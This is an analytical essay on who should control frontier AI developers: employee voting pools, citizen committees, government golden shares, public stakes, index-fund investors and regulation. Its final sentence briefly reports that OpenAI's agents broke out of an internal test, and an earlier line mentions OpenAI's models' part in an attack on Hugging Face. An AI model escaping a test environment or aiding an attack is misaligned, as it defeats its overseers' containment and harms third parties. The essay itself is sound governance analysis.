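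A veto over a short list of matters would give employees more influence than the pool's 3.0%. If the charter required the consent of most employees, with one vote each, to abolish the trust or reduce its powers, 2,650 employees at a company of 5,300 could block the change by withholding their consent. They would not need to hold $40 billion of stock, and issuing new shares would not weaken their veto.

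The list should consist of rare decisions that employees can judge from public documents, such as changes to the trust, the loss of public benefit status or the transfer of the company's models to another owner. It should not include model releases, because thousands of people cannot study confidential test results in a few days without some of the results leaking, and most employees have no more expertise in judging them than the trustees do.

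Employees may also be able to block a shareholder vote by voting with a larger holder. Shareholders can remove an OpenAI director by a two-thirds vote, so anyone with more than a third of the votes can block a removal. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake is about 22.3% and each share has one vote, employees with another 11.1% could block every removal by voting with it. The Foundation's directors could then delay a profitable model without fear of investors voting them out. An employee pool of the same size would change very little at Anthropic.

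### When employees sell or give shares away

A pool loses votes whenever its members sell. If the members in the Anthropic example sold 30% of their shares to the public, the pool would fall from 6% to 4.2% of Class A, and from 3.0% to 2.1% of the general vote. It could also fall below the 5% disclosure threshold. Many of these sales would happen for reasons unrelated to members' views of the company. People who hold most of their wealth in one stock have good reason to sell some of it, and companies often withhold part of an employee's newly vested shares to cover income tax.

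Voting power also depends on who buys employees' shares. An employee who sells on the stock market passes the vote to a stranger. When a company buys back its own shares, nobody can vote them, so the percentages of all remaining holders rise slightly. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

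Employees can end up with a smaller percentage of the shares or votes even if they never sell. Dario Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his shares in Anthropic's listing, but his part of Class A fell from 3.6% to 3.2%, mostly because the class had grown. If Amazon and Google sold all of their non-voting shares to the public, those shares would gain votes and add nearly 5 billion to Class A. The pool's part of the general vote would then drop from 3.0% to about 1.8%, even if no member sold any shares.

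Gifts to charity also transfer votes. If an employee gives Class A shares to a donor-advised fund, the charity that runs the fund becomes their owner and can vote them. It will often sell them soon afterwards to diversify. The US Internal Revenue Service ruled in 1981 that a donor who keeps the right to vote donated stock cannot deduct the gift, because the donor has given away only part of the property. The tax treatment may be different if the charity decides for itself, after the gift, to let someone else vote the shares, but the charity is free to refuse. A pool should therefore treat donated shares as lost unless it has a signed agreement with the charity.

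Under Class E, by contrast, an employee gains votes by pledging shares to charity. Whether the employee keeps those votes after donating the shares depends on the charter's wording. Suppose someone pledges 40,000 of 50,000 shares and donates them five years later. If the charter counts only pledged shares that the employee still owns, that person loses nearly all their Class E votes, while colleagues who delay their donations keep theirs. The charter should count donated shares as well as pledged ones, so that employees don't lose votes by fulfilling their pledges.

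## Why employee owners may neglect harm outside the firm

Giving employees votes protects the public only if employees will sometimes vote against their own financial interest. The usual case for employee ownership doesn't depend on that, because it concerns relations between a firm and its workers.

### What employee ownership does well

Henry Hansmann, who co-wrote the research on Danish foundations, starts with the groups that do business with a firm, such as investors, workers, customers and suppliers. Any of them could own it, and whichever does may exploit the others. Investors, for example, can hold down the pay of workers whose skills are of little use to other employers. Worker ownership removes that conflict, but workers who disagree with one another then have to run the company together.

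Hansmann (1998), in *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, concludes that employee ownership is relatively efficient when the employees in control have very similar interests, which is why it is widespread in service professions and rare in many other industries. Partners in a law firm do similar work and can agree on how to divide the profits, but an airline's pilots, mechanics and cabin crew may not agree. In an earlier article, quoted by the economics blog antidismal (2018), Hansmann suggested that such differences may be among the best explanations for why workers own so few firms.

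Employee-owned firms seem to perform a little better than others. *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*, which uses US Census data, links adopting an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) to 5.6% to 6.7% higher productivity, after allowing for management practices. US data on individual plants also show higher pay per employee after a company adopts an ESOP. But NCEO, an employee-ownership organisation, warns that perhaps only companies already doing well can set up such plans. It also summarises an analysis of 102 studies, covering 56,984 firms, which found an average correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance, enough to explain about 0.2% of the differences in performance between firms.

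Employee owners also have a good reason to keep the workplace safe, because the people who decide whether to replace a dangerous machine work next to it.

None of these benefits reaches a hospital patient who is hurt when criminals misuse an AI model. The patient has never done business with the developer, so no choice among Hansmann's groups would make that patient an owner. Employee ownership works when employees have similar interests, but that similarity could even be unhelpful here. An AI developer's engineers, salespeople and lawyers may disagree about how dangerous a model is, but if they look for common ground, they will find it in a higher share price, which nearly all of them want.

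### A vote on a risky release

Suppose a developer's employees vote on whether to release a new model. One employee owns $20 million of shares, and the release would raise the share price by 10%, a gain of $2 million. It would also raise the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees have no such vote, but the same motives would affect a vote they might have, such as one on weakening a trust.

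Value each life at $10 million, which is roughly the figure US government agencies use. The expected losses are then

0.0001 × $10 million = $1,000 for the employee, and

0.0001 × $10 million × 8 billion = $8 trillion for everyone.

An employee who cares only about money and personal survival votes yes, because $2 million is far more than the expected loss of $1,000. Caring about family makes little difference. If the employee values the lives of a partner and three children as highly as their own, the expected loss rises to $5,000.

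Caring about strangers makes a great deal of difference, even if the employee cares very little. Let w be the weight the employee gives to a loss that falls on others, where 1 means as much as a personal loss and 0 means nothing. The employee votes no if

w × $8 trillion > $2 million − $1,000,

which is true for any w above about 0.00000025. At that weight, a stranger's death counts as a loss of $2.50. Most people would pay more than that to save a stranger's life, so the proposal should lose by a wide margin.

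The release would benefit other people too. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, a 10% rise gives its shareholders a total of $150 billion, but subtracting that from $8 trillion hardly changes the result. If the model would do more than $8 trillion of good for the world, an altruistic employee should vote to release it.

### Why slightly altruistic voters can choose well

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, prove a general version of this result for shareholders of polluting companies. In their model, a company can avoid causing harm worth h by spending c, and society is better off if it does so whenever h is greater than c. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company pays s × c of the cost, and the other shareholders pay the rest. The shareholder votes to stop the pollution if

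w × [h − (1 − s) × c] > s × c.

A sole owner, for whom s is 1, stops the pollution only if w × h is greater than c. If the harm is three times the cost, the sole owner must care about strangers more than a third as much as about themselves. But as s approaches zero, the shareholder's personal cost almost disappears, and they vote to stop the pollution whenever h is greater than c, even if w is very small. So if most shareholders care even slightly about others, the majority makes the choice that is best for society. If most do not care at all, the majority votes to pollute, even when stopping would be better for society.

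Voting works better than voluntary giving here because the result binds everyone. When one person pays to clean up a river, the neighbours enjoy the clean water for free. If shareholders vote for the clean-up instead, even those who voted against it pay their part.

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate the effect of owning a large stake with a decision by the chemical company DuPont in 1984. The company could burn PFOA, a toxic chemical, for $19 million or release it into the Ohio River, at a cost to society later estimated at $350 million. DuPont chose the river. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million and brought everyone else a net gain of about $335 million. If they cared about others only 1% as much as about themselves, they would have preferred pollution. Incineration would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across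 the whole US stock market 19 cents. The comparison is hypothetical, since there is no evidence that the Bronfmans took part in the decision.

Leaving is usually less effective than voting. If a few investors sell their shares in a polluting company, others who care less buy them at a slightly lower price, and the company carries on. Broccardo and colleagues consider a boycott by workers similar in principle. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI developer in protest may be replaced by someone less worried, and will no longer see the test results. But resignations attract publicity, which can give a determined minority more influence than its votes would.

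Even selfish shareholders may also have a reason to limit harm, because they are among its victims. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, assumes that everyone benefits equally from cleaner production while the owners pay for it. If a clean-up costs $1 million and brings $2 to each of a million people, an owner with 10% of the firm pays $100,000 for a $2 benefit and opposes it. An owner with a millionth of the firm pays $1 for the same benefit and supports it. Owners with even less will support some clean-ups that cost more than their total benefit, because they pay almost nothing.

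When votes follow shares, the outcome depends on the size of the stake held by the owner in the middle of the vote. Kwok and colleagues give the example of a firm whose six owners have 7%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 33%. The 20% owner's vote is decisive. If the largest owner gives 6 percentage points to the smallest, the decisive vote passes to an owner with 15%, who wants less pollution. If the largest gives them to the 20% owner instead, that owner remains decisive but now has 26% and wants more pollution. By this reasoning, moving shares from founders to new staff who have none should never make a company less careful, but larger grants to senior staff might.

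Economists disagree about the wider claim that unequal ownership increases harm to the public. *Capital Wealth Inequality and Public Bads* examines John Roemer's argument that very unequal ownership causes more environmental damage than most people want. In the paper's alternative model, owning more capital can make a household want more damage or less.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The $2.50 result depends on what the employee believes and how much they have to lose. Each row below changes the example and shows how much the employee must value a stranger's life to vote no.

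| Case | Value of a stranger's life needed for a no vote |
|---|---|
| Original example | $2.50 |
| Refusing the release would cost the employee the whole $20 million | $25 |
| The employee thinks the risk is a hundredth of its true size | $250 |
| A rival's release would create 99% of the same risk anyway | $250 |
| All three changes together | $250,000 |

Most people would probably still meet the threshold after any one of these changes. But their effects multiply, and with all of them combined, an employee who values a stranger's life at $100,000 would vote for a release with an expected cost of $8 trillion.

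Concentrated wealth is the easiest of the three to measure. Employees often depend on one company for their salary, shares and options, whereas outside investors can spread their money. Roemer opposes worker ownership in capital-intensive economies for this reason, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *John Roemer changes his mind on a bunch of things, including socialism* (2014). In the original example, the investor with $500,000 spread across the market would gain about $1,500 from the release and have an expected personal loss of $1,000, for a net gain of $500. The employee's net gain is about 4,000 times as large. Employees who sell some shares and diversify therefore judge a release with less bias, but they also lose votes.

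Employees' estimates of the risk matter more, and nobody can check them, because there is no reliable way to measure a one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction. An employee who stands to gain $2 million can sincerely believe it is one in a million. Broccardo and colleagues assume that everyone knows how large the harm is, though they acknowledge that managers usually know more than shareholders and may withhold some of what they know because their pay depends on the company. An outside estimate of the risk, published before the vote, would help employees who want to make a good decision but are reluctant to believe bad news.

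The calculation also assumes that concern grows in proportion to the number of people harmed. Someone may value the lives of 1,000 strangers as highly as their own but feel no more concern when the number rises to 8 billion. That person counts an expected loss of about $1 million and votes yes, despite being far more altruistic than the example requires. Broccardo and colleagues cite experimental evidence that concern may not grow in proportion, and suggest that people care more about their own community than about the rest of the world.

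The belief that rivals will release anyway is the hardest to deal with, because altruism can make employees who hold it more willing to approve a release. If an employee thinks a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, voting no seems to save almost nobody. If the employee thinks the rival is more careless, releasing first may seem safer for humanity, and the employees who care most about strangers will be the keenest to vote yes. This belief is sometimes correct. But if every developer's staff holds it, each company releases a model that its employees would have preferred nobody to release. Giving employees more votes cannot solve this problem without a way to bind rivals too.

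### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no details. The board also removed its chair, Greg Brockman, who resigned as the company's president the same day.

Many employees were about to receive a lot of money. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital planned to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. According to Business Today (2023), the sale was in its final stages and could have closed the following month. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did.

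By Monday, more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did, according to Fortune (2023). The signers included Mira Murati, who had briefly been interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Sutskever was one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, but now said he deeply regretted his part in it. According to the same article, a venture capital firm had reportedly helped draft the letter, and the share sale was almost certain to fail without Altman. Microsoft had offered jobs to the whole staff, which made the threat more credible. By Tuesday, at least 725 of about 770 employees, or about 94%, had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

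Altman returned late that night, and the share sale resumed almost at once. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock at the original valuation. If current employees had sold all of it in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million, but some sellers were former staff or investors, and holdings were surely unequal. The valuation was about three times what it had been that April, according to HRKatha, and employees had until 5 January to decide whether to sell.

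Money is the simplest explanation for the letter, and later accounts from staff partly support it. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report that current and former employees did not want to join Microsoft because they found it bureaucratic and worried about losing money. If the report is accurate, many signers wanted the old company and its share sale back and had little intention of leaving.

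But there were other good reasons to sign. The letter accused the board of incompetence, a charge the board had invited by dismissing a popular chief executive without explaining why. Some employees were loyal to Altman, and others presumably believed that OpenAI's collapse would harm its mission. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, holding out would also have been uncomfortable. All these motives led to the same action, so we can't tell them apart from the number of signatures. We would learn more by comparing signing rates between employees who had a lot of stock to sell and recent hires who had none. Since 94% signed, some signatories must have had very little to sell, which suggests that money was not the only motive.

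The letter also should not be read as a vote against safety, because employees were not choosing whether to release a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

The crisis is better evidence of the power employees have without votes. Broccardo and colleagues warn that a threat to leave can succeed whether or not its goal is good for society. A trust or foundation that may have to dismiss a chief executive should expect a similar reaction if its decision threatens employees' shares. It could reduce that danger by explaining the decision on the first day and, if the company can afford it, guaranteeing any planned share sale.

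### Leaving with a warning

Equity can also discourage employees from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already worked long enough to earn. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He believed he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

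Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

The terms gave employees who owned shares a financial reason to stay quiet when the public had an interest in hearing from them. In the worked vote, an employee with a small concern for strangers could act on it by voting no. Under OpenAI's terms, an employee who wanted to warn people about a dangerous test might have had to give up millions of dollars. Few people would do that, even if they cared much more about strangers than the vote required. A developer's equity plan should let the company cancel vested shares only for serious misconduct such as fraud, and should state that safety warnings never count as misconduct. It should also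 bar the company from excluding critics from share sales, because shares in an unlisted company are worth little to someone who cannot sell them.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of several developers publicly supported tools that could slow their own industry. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and soon passed 1,200. OpenAI had disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack the week before.

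Many of the letter's signers had a great deal to lose from a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. A purely selfish shareholder would have little reason to support a mechanism that could delay profitable models, so the letter is some evidence that people with large holdings care about outsiders. They may also want to protect themselves and their families, or to slow down competitors.

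Signing required them to give up very little, though. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) points out that the request is to prepare for possible coordination, not to slow down now. Nobody had to give up a release or a share sale. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, so employees did not have to defy their managers either. The signers also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

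The letter tells us more about the belief that rivals will not wait, since it describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes a comment by Shantanu Jain, who works at OpenAI, making the same point. He wrote that each company by default has an interest in accelerating, even if humanity would be better off with slower progress.

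The signers from Anthropic included four of the seven current members of Founder LLC, enough to direct its votes. They also run the company, so they could slow its work without the government's help. But they asked for an international effort, which suggests they thought slowing Anthropic alone would achieve too little or sacrifice too much. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. A stronger test of employees' concern would be a vote to delay their own company's model for three months, at a known cost to their shares, while its rivals continued.

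### What happens to pollution when workers have a say

The closest thing to a long record of how worker-owners treat outsiders is the evidence on pollution, most of which is favourable. Lee, Kruse and Blasi (2025) studied listed US companies from 2009 to 2016 and linked broad employee share ownership to better environmental performance. They also found some evidence that trade unions strengthen the link. *From Employee-Owners to Environmental Champions*, an account by one of the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says the study's measures included toxic emissions, carbon emissions and the use of clean technology. These are firmer than the general ratings used to assess foundation-owned firms.

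Germany requires many larger companies to give workers seats on their supervisory boards, a system called codetermination. Scholz and Vitols (2019) built an index of its strength and compared it with the companies' social and environmental policies. Companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to set targets for reducing pollution but not more likely to join the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge that the researchers class as symbolic. This suggests that the workers' representatives wanted more than good publicity, although companies that set targets may not meet them.

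Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson (2026), in *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance*, studied environmental impact itself, using interviews and other data from German companies and a method for identifying the combinations of conditions under which a result occurs. They found that strong employee voice was a key factor in reducing companies' impact, even though the move to lower-carbon production can threaten jobs. The method suits a small number of complicated cases, but it cannot be used to estimate how many tonnes of pollution an extra worker on the board would prevent.

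None of this proves that worker power made the companies cleaner. Profitable, well-run companies may be able to afford both employee shares and cleaner factories, and strong unions may be common in industries that already face strict regulation. NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* describes a German reform that removed the requirement for workers to fill a third of the supervisory board at newly formed corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but kept it for slightly older ones. Researchers can therefore compare similar companies whose boards differ only because of when they were founded. Doing this with emissions data would be a much stronger test.

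Even if the link is causal, it may not carry over to AI. Vanek (2011), in *Capitalism, Economic Democracy, and Ecological Destruction of Our Planet*, argues that firms run by their workers protect the environment because the people making the decisions live in it. That is plausible for a paint factory whose employees make up a tenth of the town downstream, because they breathe the same air as their neighbours and hear when someone's child falls ill. Anthropic's 5,300 employees are about one in 1.5 million of the people a global catastrophe would harm, and an attack on a hospital's computers might harm none of them. To prevent such harms, they would have to act out of concern for strangers, on a risk they cannot see, and despite pressure from a rising share price.

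## Giving people outside the firm a say

A developer could give a share of the vote to people outside the firm, or to someone who answers to them, instead of relying on its employees to vote on their behalf. The candidates are a committee of ordinary citizens, a government, and investors who own so much of the economy that they bear part of any harm the developer causes.

### A golden share for a committee of citizens

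Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, suggested that a purpose trust could hold a golden share able to outvote all other shares. A committee would run the trust, with members either chosen by lot as a representative sample of the public or elected by stakeholders. The proposal is one sentence in a long paper on another subject, so anyone designing such a trust has to work out the details.

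Since shareholders do not vote on releases, the charter would also have to give the trust a veto over releases and risky internal tests.

To choose the committee, the trust might write to 20,000 random adults and get 1,000 volunteers. The volunteers would probably be better educated and more interested in AI than average, so the trust would sort them by age, education, region and attitude to AI, and draw from each group in proportion to its size in the population.

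The committee must be large enough that luck does not decide the outcome. If 40% of the public would want to block a release after hearing the evidence, a randomly chosen committee of 25 would have about a 15% chance of containing a majority for blocking it. With 101 members, the chance drops to about 2%.

A group of 101 people would struggle to meet at a few days' notice, so the trust needs two bodies. The full assembly could meet once a year to decide which risks are unacceptable. A panel of 12 of its members, on call for six months at a time, would apply those decisions to particular models. The assembly could include people from many countries, since Americans are only about 4% of the people a global catastrophe would harm. The panel's members would need to share a language and be able to meet within a day.

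Suppose a test on Monday shows that a model due for release on Friday can help criminals attack hospitals. The trust's staff call the panel that evening. On Tuesday and Wednesday, its members hear the company's case for release and an independent tester's case against it, and on Thursday they vote. If they split six to six, the company delays the release for up to two weeks while the assembly decides. Any three members, or the independent tester, should also be able to call the panel, because the staff may overlook a risk or want to avoid conflict.

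Members would need to be paid, sign confidentiality agreements and be banned from trading the developer's shares. A licensed trust company could be the legal trustee and carry out their decisions, as Wilmington Trust does for Palantir's founders, so members would not have to run the trust themselves.

The panel's greatest weakness is that it depends on whoever prepares the evidence. Twelve people with no technical training cannot easily tell when a summary leaves out the most worrying test. They would also face enormous pressure if seven votes could allow a release like the one in the employees' vote, worth $150 billion to shareholders. Keeping members' names secret until after the decision would make bribery and lobbying harder.

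Electing the committee would create a different problem. If ten million people could vote and 2% did, any group that turned out just over 100,000 supporters would win. A developer with many millions of users could turn out that many with a message in its own app.

Companies have tried citizens' panels, but only as advisers. Seger and colleagues mention Meta's near-global deliberation on difficult content questions and OpenAI's grants for experiments in letting the public set rules for AI. Neither gave the public a vote the company could not override.

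A milder option is to have a body chosen by lot elect directors from a list of nominees. Government officials, such as state governors, might nominate the candidates. Members would need less confidential information to compare candidates than to judge a model, and the decision would not be urgent. But whoever draws up the list could exclude anyone they find inconvenient. An easy way for Anthropic to try this would be to let such a body fill the vacant seat among its trustees, from a list that neither management nor the other trustees control.

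### The government's veto at US Steel

A government already represents the public, and it has staff, money and the power to enforce its decisions. In June 2025, the US government obtained its first golden share when President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel. The share has no economic value. According to the law firm alert *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025), the government can appoint one director, and the company needs the president's consent to:

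- reduce the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- change US Steel's name, or move its headquarters or legal home abroad
- move production or jobs out of the country
- make large acquisitions of American competitors
- close or idle existing American plants, in certain cases.

The government used its power within months. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, and 800 employees stood to lose their jobs. The company reversed its decision later that month. Transport Topics reported that the White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", so the veto may have worked without being formally used.

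That is much faster than replacing a board. But the Granite City veto kept a business running, whereas a public-interest owner of an AI developer would sometimes need to stop one. A similar share in a developer might let a president forbid the closure of a data centre but give no power over a model. If the list did cover models, much would depend on whether the president was willing to use the veto. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in September 2026 Trump rejected calls from AI executives to slow the development of frontier models, so he would have been unlikely to use a golden share to delay one.

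The president directly controls the US Steel share. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that he holds it and named an under secretary of commerce to use the vetoes. US Steel had described the board seat as one for an independent director, but Trump gave it to a Commerce Department lawyer, who is hardly independent of the president, though he or she may be independent of the company. For an AI developer, a better holder would be a technical agency that can test models itself and must publish its reasons for each veto.

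A *Harvard Law Review* article, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, defends the golden share as more flexible than fixed conditions because the company can argue its case each time. It also concludes that a court challenge would probably fail, partly because the law bars courts from reviewing a president's finding that an acquisition threatens national security. Cooley and colleagues worry that the government could now in effect nationalise any business with a conceivable link to national or economic security. The agreement behind the U.S. Steel share is secret. If a president misused such a share, outsiders might not know the terms or have much hope of enforcing them.

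The law that Trump used covers foreign investment in American companies, so it can't be used to obtain a golden share in a developer with only domestic owners. The European Court of Justice has struck down several golden shares held by European governments because they restricted the free movement of capital without justification.

### A state that regulates and profits

Two months after the US Steel deal, the government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel that gave it a financial interest but very little control. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the terms. Intel would issue up to 433 million shares, roughly 10% of the company, for about $8.9 billion, most of which the government had already promised as grants. The government must vote with Intel's board, except on matters that affect the agreement or Intel's relationship with the government. It has no board seat or special right to information,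 according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

A shareholder that agrees to always vote with the board can make a company harder for outsiders to influence. If a government holds 10% of the votes on those terms, the board's opponents need almost 56% of the remaining votes to win. A fund that holds shares in an AI developer for the public should not accept that condition.

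The warrants in the Intel deal would suit a public-interest owner better. They let the government buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. Using them would dilute other shareholders' stakes. A developer could give a public fund similar warrants that become usable only if the developer abolishes its trust or moves its models to a company without one. Investors who wanted either change would have to weigh it against the dilution.

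In 2026, politicians and AI executives proposed public stakes in AI developers. In April, OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, as Thubron reports in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was floating the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). When Time later asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might." Anthropic had reportedly held no talks about such a stake.

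Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more ambitious bill in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders estimates the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote its shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to Newsday. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

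The fund's power would depend on how the bill treats existing voting structures. American Action Forum, a critic of the bill, notes that companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. If Anthropic gave the fund new Class A shares equal in number to all its existing shares, the fund would own half of the company but have only about 35% of the general vote. Founder LLC would still have 50.1%, and the trust would still choose its four directors. Sanders seems to have anticipated this problem. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he also calls for equal public representation on each company's board, which would matter far more than the shares.

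Critics object that the state would then both regulate AI companies and profit from them. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $62 billion at its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a safety rule lowered the share price by 10%, the government would lose about $6 billion on paper. Under Sanders's plan, a similar fall across the industry would cost the fund $700 billion. He wants the fund to pay an annual dividend of 5%, or more than $1,000 per American. The same fall would cut a family of four's payment by about $400, which few politicians would want to explain before an election.

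But the government already has a large interest in these companies' success, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake would add to this existing conflict of interest, whereas a 50% stake would make it several times worse. Owning shares would also let the government see the cost of a safety rule on the day it announces the rule, which taxes do not.

A government stake in only some developers could also distort competition. When the government invested in Intel, Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that technology companies might buy inferior Intel chips to please Trump (Fortune, 2025). If the government owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, its departments might feel similar pressure to choose OpenAI's models. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman) raises the possibility that AI companies might even welcome public ownership as insurance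 against regulation.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) favours small, non-voting stakes whose returns go to a separate fund instead of the general budget. This arrangement would limit political interference and share some of the wealth, but it would do nothing to prevent external harm because the public would have no votes.

A foreign state's fund has even less reason to protect the developer's neighbours. The Emirati investment company MGX took part in a sale that had raised $11 billion for OpenAI by early November 2026, according to Arab 48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026). The investors in that sale together received less than 1% of OpenAI, and its investors cannot appoint directors, so MGX's formal influence is probably small.

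### Investors who own the whole market

Large pension and index funds own a small part of almost every listed company. If criminals use an AI model to shut down banks and factories, these funds lose money on their shares in those businesses. This gives the funds a financial reason to limit some of the harm an AI model does outside the firm that built it.

Take the release from the first section, which earns the developer $100 million and costs a hospital and its patients $300 million. Suppose a fund owns 5% of the developer and 5% of every other listed company, and a fraction f of the harm falls on those companies. The fund gains $5 million from the developer and loses

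0.05 × f × $300 million.

The fund is better off without the release only if f, the share of the loss that falls on companies it owns, is more than a third. If the hospital is a listed company and bears half of the loss, the fund should oppose the release. If the hospital is public, or patients bear most of the harm, the fund profits from the release. The release may also earn money for chipmakers and cloud providers that the fund owns. If together they gain another $100 million, f has to be more than two-thirds for the fund to be better off without the release.

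These funds are therefore better at guarding against damage to businesses than against injury and death. Managers often argue that a delay would hand their customers to a rival. Here the funds have an advantage over founders and employees, because a fund that owns shares in both companies loses little when customers switch. It could ask all the companies it invests in to wait, although American antitrust law may discourage that, and it has no influence over a rival whose shares it cannot buy.

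In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want investors to ask each developer who can stop a dangerous system, publish which developers answer, and vote accordingly. They argue that fund trustees who ignore a risk someone has named in public cannot later claim they didn't know about it.

Outside shareholders have limited voting power at most leading developers. Anthropic's founders have about 61% of the general vote when they agree, so a proposal they oppose would get only about 39% even if every other Class A holder supported it. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, investors other than Musk have less than 20% of the vote. Diversified funds have more power at Microsoft, which trains its own models and gives every common share one vote.

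Unequal voting rights also make shareholder proposal results easy to misread. If a safety proposal at Anthropic won 30% of the general vote with the founders opposed, about 77% of the votes not held by the founders would have supported it. A company with a controlling shareholder should publish both percentages. The board could still ignore the result, since such proposals are usually advisory.

Investors have more leverage when a company needs their money. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in late 2026, but raised only $11 billion in the first part of the sale, at a lower price. Arab 48 attributes the weaker demand to caution about high valuations. Investors with this leverage could also ask for a stronger safety committee, although a single fund that insists on one may lose its place to another fund.

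### Liability, insurance and regulation

Laws can bind a developer regardless of who owns it. They can also bind its rivals, which a shareholder in only one company cannot do.

| | When it acts | Does it bind rivals? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public golden share | Before a release or test | No | The company must agree to create it |
| Liability | After the harm, though the prospect of paying may deter it | Yes, where courts can reach them | A company cannot pay more than it has |
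| Insurance | When the insurer sets the price | Only if laws or customers require it | The insurer has no stake in losses above the policy's limit |
| Regulation | Before or after the harm | Yes, within the regulator's territory | Regulators may lack skill or resolve |

In the hospital example, a purely selfish developer gives up the $100 million release if it expects a more than one-in-three chance of paying the full $300 million. The hospital may struggle to make payment that likely, because it would have to show that the model made the attack possible and that the developer, not just the criminals, was to blame.

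Insurance would put a price on the risk before a model is released. If an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance of a $300 million claim, it will charge at least $30 million, and it may offer a discount for better safeguards. But an insurer whose policy covers losses up to $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion.

That makes regulation the most suitable tool for the largest risks. Seger and colleagues suggest that governments could require authorisation before a developer releases a large model, and enforce the rules with fines or licences. But regulators can fail as badly as trustees. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that American regulators let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed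 in 2023. The agreement on internal controls and outside audits that AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 is voluntary.

Unlike a regulator, an owner can act on a suspicion before anyone has written a rule, and it can change who runs the company. A good owner is most useful where the law is slow or vague, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test.

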